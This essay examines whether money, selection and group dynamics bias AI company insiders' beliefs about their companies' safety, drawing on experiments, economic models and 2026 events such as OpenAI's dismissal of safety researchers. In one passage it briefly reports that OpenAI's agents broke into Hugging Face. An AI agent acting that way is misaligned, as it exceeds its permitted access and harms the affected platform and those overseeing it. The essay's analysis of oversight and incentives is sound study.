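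The bias was small but hard to shift. At two of the tournaments, the prize for accuracy was either €5 or €50. The larger prize did not detectably reduce the bias about facts, and it reduced overconfidence by an amount that could easily have been due to chance. After debaters heard the other side's arguments for an hour, the bias was about the same, even though they could count more arguments for that side.

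More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, but no less biased about which side had the stronger case. This is discouraging for AI insiders because their disagreements, like the one between Amodei and Zarkesh, are mostly about how to weigh facts that both sides accept.

The researchers also found a reason why people might persuade themselves. Judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side. An AI executive who has to win over recruits and legislators may likewise be more persuasive if he believes what he is saying. If so, the bias should be worse among people whose jobs involve making the company's case than among engineers who seldom do. Asking both groups the same questions about their employer could test this.

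### Higher pay and the choice of adviser

People in these experiments did not stand to gain much by reaching a particular conclusion. Ambuehl (2024) offered larger sums in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*. "Undue inducement" is the worry, common in medical ethics, that a big enough payment will stop people from thinking clearly about a risk. This worry is one reason many countries limit what researchers can pay volunteers in clinical trials.

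Ambuehl offered 671 American undergraduates either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects. The students knew that their payment had been set at random, so a high offer did not suggest that the insects were especially nasty. Before deciding, some of them chose between a video on reasons to eat insects and one on reasons not to. The higher offer raised the share choosing the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%.

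The encouragement may then have affected what they did. The higher payment raised willingness to eat the insects from 38% to 71% among students who could watch a video, and from 36% to 59% among students who had no video. But the difference between those increases, 33 and 23 percentage points, was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, 406 participants were offered between €20 and €80 to risk losing €100. They could first consult either a bold adviser, who tended to recommend taking the risk, or a cautious one, who tended to advise against it. Higher pay made people more likely to choose the bold adviser, and that choice affected whether they took the risk.

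All this looks like motivated reasoning, but Ambuehl shows that a perfectly rational person could do the same. Suppose that the loss is as likely as not. The bold adviser always recommends going ahead when it is safe, and also does so half the time when it isn't. The cautious adviser always warns of a real loss, but also gives a warning half the time when there is nothing to fear. (These error rates are invented.)

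Someone offered €20 should consult the cautious adviser, whose "go ahead" is never wrong. A "go ahead" from the bold adviser leaves a one-in-three chance of losing €100, which is too much risk for €20 but worth taking for €60. The bold adviser also says "go ahead" three times as often, so for someone offered €60, following the bold adviser is worth €20 on average, compared with €15 for the cautious one. The better-paid person therefore picks the more encouraging adviser without any self-deception, and will have accurate beliefs on average as long as they remember that this adviser is too encouraging.

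Showing that AI insiders mostly read and talk to people who agree with them therefore doesn't prove that they are biased, unless critics also show that insiders fail to allow for it. Ambuehl's participants made mistakes, but higher pay did not worsen them in a way that would justify capping the pay. Judging by how much they wanted to be paid after handling the insects, students made a choice that left them worse off about a fifth of the time when offered $3 and just under a tenth of the time when offered $30.

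This is the best evidence against the idea that large sums cloud people's judgment, but it applies poorly to AI insiders. A student who talks himself into eating mole crickets has to eat them, whereas an engineer who wrongly concludes that Anthropic makes the world safer keeps her salary and equity while other people bear almost all the harm from her mistake. Getting the answer right would hardly reduce the danger to her, since the company would carry on without her. Ambuehl points out that most research on motivated reasoning concerns cases like hers, in which the bias benefits the person who has it, for example by letting them think well of themselves while avoiding a burdensome duty.

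### Can people notice the bias in themselves?

The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment knew that their role had biased their private estimates, rating the effect at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. But they underestimated its size, so an agent who tried to correct for the bias would have corrected far too little. The sellers' agents thought that their role had raised their estimates by $0.9 million on average, but those estimates were $3.6 million above the professors' figure. The buyers' agents thought that it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million, but they were $4.2 million below that figure. In the follow-up, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

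Warning people doesn't seem to help. Babcock and colleagues report that when they told litigants about the bias, the litigants stayed just as biased and settled no more often. They expected their opponents to be biased and seemed to think they themselves were immune.

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this pattern and found that people rate themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average person. This is partly because we judge other people's bias by what they do, but judge our own by looking inward. When we find no trace of a bias there, we conclude that we don't have it.

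Doctors show the same blind spot about money. *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), by Michael Steinman, Michael Shlipak and Stephen McPhee, reports a survey of trainee doctors about drug companies' gifts and promotions. Of the trainees, 61% said that these did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought that other doctors were equally unaffected. So at least 45% must have believed that the gifts and promotions influenced other doctors but not themselves. Some of them may have been right, but a patient could not tell which.

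Asking people how prone they are to self-deception doesn't identify those who deceive themselves either. In *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin gave people a chance to cheat on mathematics problems in a way they could excuse as unintentional. A questionnaire about self-deception did not predict who cheated.

Some AI insiders do not think the problem applies to them. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee with equity in the company wrote that the equity did not affect their decisions very much. They said they did not notice it influencing them when they argued inside the company for things that would cost the company money: "I'm not sure I've literally ever thought about it in that setting". Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no particular reason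 to take their word for it.

Another weakness of the employee's report is that it covers only occasions when they had already decided that Anthropic should do something costly. If equity biases people, it should mostly do so earlier, by making the costly option seem unnecessary. An employee who has come to believe that a model is safe enough to release has no reason to argue against releasing it, and so would remember no struggle with their conscience.

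The employee also said that if personal wealth drove them, they would put much more effort into reducing their taxes. This is better evidence than introspection, because somebody else could check their behaviour. They had also made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity. They admitted that money meant for donations could bias them too, but said that their own shares added little to that motive, because colleagues with similar priorities would be giving away far more.

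The employee also thought that living in Berkeley or San Francisco and spending every day with colleagues distorted people's views far more than equity did. The experiments give this some support, since working for a client biased the agents whether or not they gained from it. If the employee is right, the critics have blamed the wrong cause but may still be right that insiders' judgment is biased. The employee acknowledged this, and listed a secure, high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know among their own likely sources of bias.

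### From the experiments to an AI company

A bias as small as the debaters' would change few people's conclusions by itself. Suppose half the staff of an AI company would conclude, if they had no stake in the answer, that the company lowers the risk of catastrophe. Opposing debaters differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, so each side had moved about half that far from neutral. The same shift at the company would raise the share of believers from 50% to about 55%. The buyers' and sellers' agents differed by much more, about 1.2 standard deviations, and a shift of half that gap would raise the share to about 73%. If nearly everyone at a company believes that it reduces risk, even a bias of the larger size can't be the full explanation.

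The bias could well be larger in an AI company than in a laboratory, mainly because the question is harder to settle. The agents' estimates could be checked against those of a panel of professors, and the litigants' guesses against a ruling that already existed. No such benchmark exists for what the world would be like without Anthropic. Thompson and Loewenstein found that negotiators' judgments of fairness became more biased as the situation became more complex, and judging Anthropic's effect on the world is very complex.

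Time probably makes things worse too. The debaters had 15 minutes to persuade themselves, but an insider may spend years defending the same position. Moore and Loewenstein describe how professionals can slide into misconduct through small, ambiguous decisions, because changing course would mean admitting the earlier ones were wrong. An engineer who has helped release five models has a similar reason to think releasing the sixth is fine. But years on the job also give insiders more chances to learn they were wrong.

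The experiments involved sums from about a dollar to a hundred euros, while an insider can have millions of dollars at stake. Nobody has shown that the bias keeps growing with the money, so it is unclear whether millions distort judgment more than $3 does. The agents' pay scheme had no clear effect, and multiplying the payment for eating insects by ten moved the choice of video by only 7.5 percentage points.

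Moore and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the weak effect of pay. Someone who is paid to argue a case can tell himself he did it for the money, so he doesn't need to change his mind about the case. People without that excuse have to reconcile their beliefs with their behaviour in some other way. An engineer who thinks AI might kill everyone is unlikely to be comfortable saying she builds it for the salary, so by this logic idealists would be more likely to deceive themselves than people who openly work for the money.

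Insiders also have a strong reason to get the answer right, since they and their families would die in the catastrophe they fear. The experiments suggest that wanting to be accurate is not enough. A €50 prize did not remove the debaters' bias, and the agents stayed biased when only accuracy could earn them more. €50 is a much weaker incentive than survival, but students who listed the weaknesses in their own case became much less biased without any extra reward, so how people try to be accurate may matter more than how much they want to be.

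The last difference is that AI researchers apply to Anthropic rather than being assigned to it at random, and many believed in its strategy before they owned any shares. Their stake did not create that belief, but it may make the belief harder to give up. We can't learn from the experiments how often that happens, because their participants started without a view to defend. A more informative study would ask the same people what they think of a company before they apply, and again after they have joined it or been turned down.

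## How can a whole company come to share a mistaken belief?

A whole workforce can be wrong about its employer even if pay doesn't distort anyone's judgment. People apply to companies they think well of, so those who overestimate a company are more likely to end up working there.

### Who joins and who stays

Suppose that joining a certain AI company does harm, which we score as −1, and that many qualified people consider a job there. Each honestly estimates the effect of joining. Their estimates are right on average but vary, with a standard deviation of 2. People join if their own estimate is above zero.

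About 31% of these people join, with an average estimate of about +1.3, and all of them mistakenly believe they are doing good. Those who decline are right that joining does harm, but on average they overestimate the harm, with an average estimate of −2.0. This result doesn't depend on the critics' premise that stakes distort sincere belief.

A visitor would learn very little by polling the staff. If joining did good, scored at +1, the staff would be just as unanimous, and their average estimate would be +2.0 instead of +1.3. The share of people who turned the company down would be far more informative, because 31% would turn down the good company and 69% the harmful one. Outsiders seldom know that figure, and it leaves out the many people with objections who never apply.

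Experience on the job doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Suppose each employee gathers new evidence, as good as what they started with, and averages the new estimate with the old one. The staff's average belief drops from +1.3 to about +0.1, which is much closer to the truth, and 46% of them now think the company does harm. But if those people resign, the average rises again to about +1.0, and the remaining staff are all still wrong, even though they have honestly reconsidered the question.

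Real applicants also care about salary and interesting problems, so selection is probably weaker than this. Their errors aren't independent, because people in AI safety read many of the same essays. A mistake they share can't cancel out, even in the average judgment of everyone who considered the job.

### One group is enough to start a company

Selection also affects which companies exist. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step that affects everybody. If the step is harmful, one agent who overestimates its value is enough to make it happen. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimates the value of the prize.

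In this model, V is the true value of the step, and F(x) is the chance that an agent's error is below x. Each agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V). If the agents' errors are independent, at least one of N agents makes this mistake with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is then about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

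Starting a frontier AI company is roughly this kind of step, since a group with talent and investors doesn't need other researchers to agree. Even founders with no interest in money and no bias in their reasoning would have cause to wonder whether they went ahead because they had made the largest error. Bostrom and colleagues say a rational agent should ask what the step is worth given that everyone else decided against it. In one example, where true values and errors are equally spread out, an agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four.

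One of their historical cases involves reasoning similar to that of AI companies. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

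Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the agents who could act, but they note that this excludes people who can't act only because they decided long ago that the step was a bad idea and never built up the means to take it. Leaving them out biases the vote towards going ahead. For the same reason, agreement among the heads of frontier AI companies that taking part is better than standing aside is weak evidence, since anyone who chose to stand aside does not head a frontier company.

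The model fits AI companies imperfectly because it assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, whereas Amodei's case for Anthropic is that it matters who builds the technology. Bostrom and colleagues concede that defiant individuals have often done good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. But humanity has survived every unilateral act so far, so history is a poor guide to acts that could cause extinction.

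### When colleagues' denial is catching

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) adds a motive to be wrong, which the explanations so far have lacked, and shows how wishful thinking can spread through an organisation even if people never infer anything from one another's opinions.

In the model, members of a group each decide whether to work on a joint project, and working costs c. Each member eventually receives

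θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × colleagues' average work],

where θ is the project's value and 1 − α is the share of a member's payoff that depends on colleagues. Before deciding, everybody sees the same signal. Good news, which has probability q, means that θ takes a high value, θH. Bad news means that it takes a low value, θL, and nobody who accepted the bad news would choose to work.

Members care about the final payoff, but they also feel hope or dread until it arrives, which gives them a reason to suppress bad news. A member can face the news and stop working, or deny it and keep working. People who habitually deny bad news can't fully trust their own optimism, so they are only as hopeful as they were before the news came.

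Suppose that, if everyone works, the project brings each member +100 after good news and −100 after bad. Good news has a probability of 80%, working costs 10, and a fifth of the payoff depends on the member's own work. Hope or dread counts for a quarter as much as the payoff itself. With these invented figures, a member's total after bad news is:

| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny the news |
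|---|---|---|
| Member faces it | 0 | −100 |
| Member denies it | −5 | −95 |

Among realists, a member in denial gives up 10 points to work and loses another 20 through that work, and the 25 points gained from hope don't make up for it. Among deniers, a member who faces the news loses 80 points through colleagues' work and another 20 to dread. A member who joins in the denial loses the same 80, loses another 20 through their own work, and gives up 10 to do it, but gains 15 from hope in the meantime and ends up 5 points better off. The same people with the same evidence can therefore settle into either realism or denial, depending on what their colleagues do.

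Denial is catching here because θL is negative, which means that colleagues who carry on after bad news do the member harm. Their denial makes the truth worse, and a worse truth is harder to face. If θL were positive, colleagues' excessive optimism would soften the bad news and make it easier to accept. For a group to be able to settle either way, the harm must also be large enough:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

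In the example, the left-hand side is 40 and the right-hand side, which is the loss a member suffers from colleagues' denial, is 80. If only 30% of a member's payoff depended on colleagues, the right-hand side would be 30 and the group would have only one stable outcome.

When the condition holds, collective denial becomes more likely as members' fortunes depend more on one another. Companies whose staff hold most of their wealth in company shares should therefore be more prone to denial than those whose staff have diversified, and a lock-up that stops staff selling should make it worse. Bénabou also expects denial in ventures that use new, complex technology and usually make money but carry a small chance of disaster. Leaders' beliefs should spread to staff more than staff's beliefs spread to leaders, because a manager's delusions can harm workers, who may lose their jobs, much more than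 workers' delusions can harm the manager.

Anthropic fits this description better than Google DeepMind does, but not exactly. Its leaders talk openly about catastrophe, so any denial would have to concern something narrower, such as evidence that Anthropic itself makes a catastrophe more likely. That evidence would not necessarily threaten the share price, so shared equity gives staff a less direct reason to deny it than to deny a flaw that could lead to a failed launch or a lawsuit. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, so fear of it gives people outside the company a reason to ignore the evidence too.

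Evidence from other industries suggests that employees can share a mistaken belief in their own business. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved out of it, though they could have at nearly any time. Bénabou also cites research by Cheng and colleagues on the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than real estate lawyers or analysts covering other industries. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed in the market. But people who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business, so this may again be selection. To separate selection from the effect of financial stakes, researchers could compare how employees who held similar views when they joined, but now own different numbers of shares,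 react to the same bad news.

The model also suggests why groups treat dissenters badly. Once people have committed themselves, bad news only spoils their hopes, so they would rather not hear it. But this denial leaves them worse off on average, so they would all benefit from agreeing, before any news arrives, to protect whistleblowers.

### How a company can overrule its own staff

Even without a shared delusion, a company can take risks that its employees would reject. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post from November 2025, observes that in purely financial terms, bankruptcy is as bad for a company as the end of the world. A company run only for profit would therefore accept a 10% chance of destroying the world to avoid a certain loss of 20% of its market share. The post lists ways this could happen even if virtually every employee objected. An OpenAI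 researcher who posts as leogao replied with guesses about which of these apply at OpenAI.

The post suggests that a company could, without anybody planning it, come to hire people who underestimate the danger or are too shy to object. According to leogao, this selective hiring is "very real". He says many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. He guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't take the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

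If he is right, selection works differently at different companies. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, so they had probably asked themselves whether joining would help, as in the worked example. OpenAI's typical employee may never have asked, and if so, their staying is no evidence that the work reduces risk, because they haven't judged whether it does.

Another commenter was astonished that colleagues who see the same evidence every day could disagree so deeply with their own leaders. Leogao answered that for most people a job is just a job, and asked whether the average Waymo employee has very strong beliefs about the future of self-driving cars. He added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and that new arrivals brought the habits of Google or Amazon with them. Someone replied that OpenAI had not started out this way, and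 argued that it had in effect filtered out people with strong views on safety.

Leogao doubts that OpenAI keeps staff calm by hiding information. The post's example is three facts that together reveal a danger, each known to a separate team. He says teams in big companies fail to talk to each other even without secrecy, and that secrecy rarely decides whether someone worries about extinction. He thinks it matters more that promotions and resources go to work that is obviously useful to the company. Safety research does much better if researchers can argue that it will improve a model's abilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. These incentives could shift a company's research toward present-day models without changing what anybody believes about future ones.

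The post also describes firing dissenters as a coordination problem. If the company replaces anyone who objects with someone who complies, the harmful project goes ahead anyway, and each employee may decide that objecting is pointless. Leogao confirms that colleagues justify their work by saying that someone else would do it. But he says people don't really get fired for caring about extinction. The main exception he mentions is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). More often, worried staff feel sidelined and leave.

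These are the guesses of one employee who stayed at OpenAI. They are still useful because several are unflattering to the company, which makes it less likely that he was simply defending it.

The post suggests that a company could confine knowledge of a danger to one isolated team, then underfund the team until its members leave. OpenAI has now dissolved three safety teams, most recently the one that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. That fits the suggestion but doesn't confirm it. Splitting up a team stops its members from putting the evidence together as a group, but it can also spread their knowledge through the company.

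### The dismissals at OpenAI

Almost a year after leogao's comments, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

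OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specifics. In a statement, the company denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out" and said its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

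The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak says his job was to communicate with METR, and a manager told him the problem was how he had done it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI supported this work, and Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

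The researchers agree with OpenAI that Korbak dealt closely with METR and that Wang opened the email. They mainly dispute whether they broke any rule and whether that was the real reason OpenAI fired them. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues say it was still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages.

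The researchers are more worried that their former colleagues will now be afraid to speak. Whether that happens depends less on OpenAI's real reason than on what the remaining staff think it was. An employee who can't tell which act was unacceptable may avoid anything similar, including legitimate conversations with outside evaluators. Staff would then hear less criticism and might mistake their colleagues' silence for agreement.

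OpenAI's position has some merit too. A company that can't trust its safety staff with secrets will tell them less, which will make them worse at spotting danger. OpenAI's employees had also spoken up before the dismissals, when 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The letter offers only the impressions of three former employees, but an anonymous survey could show whether staff have become more cautious since the dismissals.

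### Do colleagues distort judgment more than shares do?

The Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post thought that where people live influences their views at least ten times as much as equity does. That figure is a guess, but the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents somewhat supports the general idea.

Living in the Bay Area can't explain much of the disagreement over Anthropic, though, because the AI safety community there includes some of the company's fiercest critics as well as its staff. If the local culture misleads everyone in it, that is a reason to trust both sides less. Daily contact with Anthropic colleagues is a better candidate explanation, since only the staff have it.

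The influence of colleagues is also hard to separate from that of equity. Unvested shares keep people at the company, among the same colleagues, for years. In some cases in Bénabou's model, people who would never deny bad news on their own all deny it in a group, because each member's fortunes depend on the others. The employee could therefore be right that giving up their own shares would change nothing, and Anthropic's staff could still think more clearly if none of them had shares, as critics argue.

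Even if colleagues influence people's judgment more than equity does, their influence need not be harmful. Equity always rewards the company's commercial success, whereas colleagues can encourage each other either to face bad news or to deny it, and in Bénabou's model either culture can sustain itself. To measure the two influences, a company could compare people on the same team who own very different amounts of stock, and people with similar holdings who work in different offices.

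### Can every company be the one that should lead?

A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think their own company would use power better than whichever one replaced it. Only some versions of this belief can be true of every company at once.

| What staff at every company believe | Could all of them be right? |
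|---|---|
| "My company is the best one to lead." | No, only one could be |
| "My company would use power better than the one that would replace it." | Only if some replacements would come from outside the group |
| "Given that the others exist, the risk is lower with my company than without it." | Yes |
| "My own work lowers the risk." | Yes |

If an existing rival would take the place of any AI company that quit, the belief that the replacement would be worse is false for at least one company, because the worst company has no worse rival. If the likely replacement is a reckless newcomer, staff at every existing company could be right to prefer their own.

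The participation judgment is the belief that risk is lower with one's own company in the industry than without it. This can be true of every company even when the industry does harm. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% with three companies, 21% with any two, 22% with any one and 5% with none. Given the other two, each company lowers the risk by one percentage point, but together the three raise it from 5% to 20%. Staff who say that somebody else would build the technology anyway may therefore be right about their own company and still have reason to support an agreement that all three stop.

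Selection alone is enough to make staff at different companies hold conflicting beliefs. Suppose four companies are equally good, and applicants' honest estimates of each one vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each applicant joins the company they rate highest, staff at all four will overrate their own employer by about 2.1 points on average and underrate its rivals by about 0.7. Zarkesh's warning about thinking too badly of competitors therefore applies even to people who have never owned shares.

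If staff at four companies each believe that theirs is the best one to lead, at least three of the workforces are wrong. An employee who knew only that they worked at one of the four should put the chance that their workforce is right at no more than 25%. To be more confident, they need evidence that favours their own company over the others, such as a better record of delaying unsafe releases. Agreement from brilliant colleagues isn't such evidence, because staff at the other companies have that too.

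It isn't clear how widespread the conflict is. The commenter cited no survey, and if leogao is right, most of OpenAI's staff may have no view on which company should lead. Staff at different companies may also want different things from the leading company, such as openness or caution, and each group could be right by its own standard.

The conflict matters most for companies that try to stay ahead of their rivals. A company that did only safety research could lower the risk even if it wasn't the best one to lead, but one that also builds the most capable models, and speeds up its rivals by doing so, needs a further reason to think the world is better off with it ahead. If its reason is that its rivals would lead less responsibly, staff at those rivals may be saying the same about it.

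## Do AI insiders speak and act as the argument predicts?

Most of what AI insiders say and do would look the same whether or not money and status had changed their beliefs. An Anthropic engineer who tells her friends that the company makes the world safer may believe this because it is true, or because believing it lets her keep a well-paid job. To test the critics' argument, we need observations that would be more likely in one case than in the other.

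The most direct test would compare people's opinions of a company before and after they gained a stake in it. Researchers could also put the same question to similarly knowledgeable people with and without a stake. Without such comparisons, we can look at whether insiders act on their stated beliefs when doing so costs them money. A sacrifice is harder to fake than a statement, but it is better evidence of someone's sincerity than of how they reached their belief.

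### Fears older than the companies

Alexander comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. His record of Amodei's views starts in October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, with a 62-page debate about strategy between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky (an early theorist of AI risk) and others. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to develop AI first. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to the question of how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

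Amodei was afraid of AI before he had a job in technology, and he still is now that he owns billions of dollars of shares in an AI company. If his stake had led him to give up any belief, the belief that AI is dangerous was an obvious candidate, because a frightened public might demand that companies like his shut down.

We have no such record for the participation judgment. Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2017, so he presumably thought that worried people could do good inside an AI company. OpenAI was a non-profit without shares at the time, so this modest belief predates his equity. The stronger belief, that the world needed another frontier company and that this company had to stay at the frontier, came with Anthropic. According to Nolan, the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology.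 Some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei.

We can't tell from the order of events whether the founders first concluded that a more careful company would help or first wanted to run one. People who honestly reached that conclusion might well start a company, and people who wanted to run one would find the conclusion attractive. Founding Anthropic added a second strategy to the cooperation Amodei favoured in 2017. He has not given up on cooperation, since he now calls on AI companies to slow down together.

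The statement Carlsmith published before starting at Anthropic is a better baseline. He showed it to the company's communications staff first, but he was speaking only for himself, and his doubts are specific enough to compare with what he says in a few years.

Some insiders lose their stakes, so we can also run the comparison in the other direction. Alexander points to the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both began warning the public in 2023, while Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Critics would expect this pattern, but LeCun was dismissing the danger long before he started the company. Alexander also counts Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, which is questionable because Hinton had just quit his job at Google. Someone who speaks up on leaving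 a company may have changed his mind, or may just be free to say what he already thought.

### What surveys can and can't compare

Alexander's evidence that outsiders are just as worried as insiders comes mainly from the survey of 1,580 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 72% also wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. Grace led three earlier surveys in the series, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

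These surveys mostly cover outsiders, because few people who present papers at AI conferences work for a frontier company. AI Impacts compared the 2023 answers from academia and industry, but that doesn't isolate insiders, because "industry" includes researchers at banks, chip makers and small start-ups, which may have no part in building frontier models.

Even a survey that isolated them would be affected by who chooses to work at these companies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much a self-selected group's estimates can differ from those of others. In 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. More than two years later, people at a public event on the subject at Harvard answered a slightly different question before it began, and their median was about 50%.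 So if Anthropic's staff put the danger at 30%, we couldn't conclude that working there had changed their estimate.

More recent survey questions come a little closer to measuring conduct. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Insiders have said similar things, including the OpenAI employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. They may not be arguing against their own financial interest, although they appear to be. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) describes critics who think that a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them just as others are trying to catch up. An engineer at a leading company might therefore benefit financially from a freeze that preserved the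 company's lead.

Insiders can also want the whole industry to slow down whatever they think of their own employer. No published survey appears to have asked insiders and outsiders whether a particular company's existence makes catastrophe more or less likely. A useful survey would ask current staff, former staff, academics and people who turned down job offers, and would record how much equity each holds.

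*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares insiders and outsiders on a different question, how fast AI would improve, by checking their forecasts against 18 months of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the general public and superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it most. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

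The leaders erred in the direction that would please investors, as the critics would predict, but people with nothing to gain made larger errors in the other direction. This should make us less confident that a stake ruins someone's judgment in general. But the leaders soon find out whether their forecasts of AI progress were right, which may keep their errors small. They get no such correction on their judgment that their work reduces risk.

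### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He called their safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though not fake, and said that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

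Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. If his grant vested evenly over the usual four years, staying two more months would have given him an eighth of it. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had accused that company of the same recklessness.

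This is good evidence that Coxon means what he says about the danger, and it counts against the view that such warnings are marketing. It is less relevant to whether stakes distort belief, because he had little time to accumulate wealth or loyalties at Anthropic, and the critics would expect doubters to leave early, before they have much to lose. But he concluded that both of his employers were behaving irresponsibly despite three years in the industry and a holding in OpenAI.

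The people who stayed are more interesting. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was right, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Anthropic sold its shares to the public ten weeks later. If working there made people blind to every unwelcome fact about the company, one of its senior scientists would hardly have written that. (Anthropic's prospectus also warned of existential risks to humanity, but that counts for much less, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.)

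paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. That is right about the danger but wrong about participation, which depends partly on what rivals would do. Stanciuc writes that nobody involved believes they can stop alone, because the frontier would pass to whoever worries least. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh had already picked out distrust of competitors as a weak point in the case for Anthropic, and here a second former employee describes colleagues who may have too much of it. Coxon, too, has reason to think that the arguments for staying were bad ones.

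So8res gives an example of Amodei interpreting criticism in a way that suited Anthropic. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that reading almost immediately, and his first post had said that neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei may have sincerely misread Coxon, or he may have been protecting Anthropic on television. We can't tell which, and only a sincere misreading would be the kind of distortion the critics allege.

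### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him, like other departing employees, to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk equity that Alexander values at $2 million. He had already earned his shares and stood to lose them only because he wanted to be free to speak, whereas Coxon gave up shares that he would have earned by staying.

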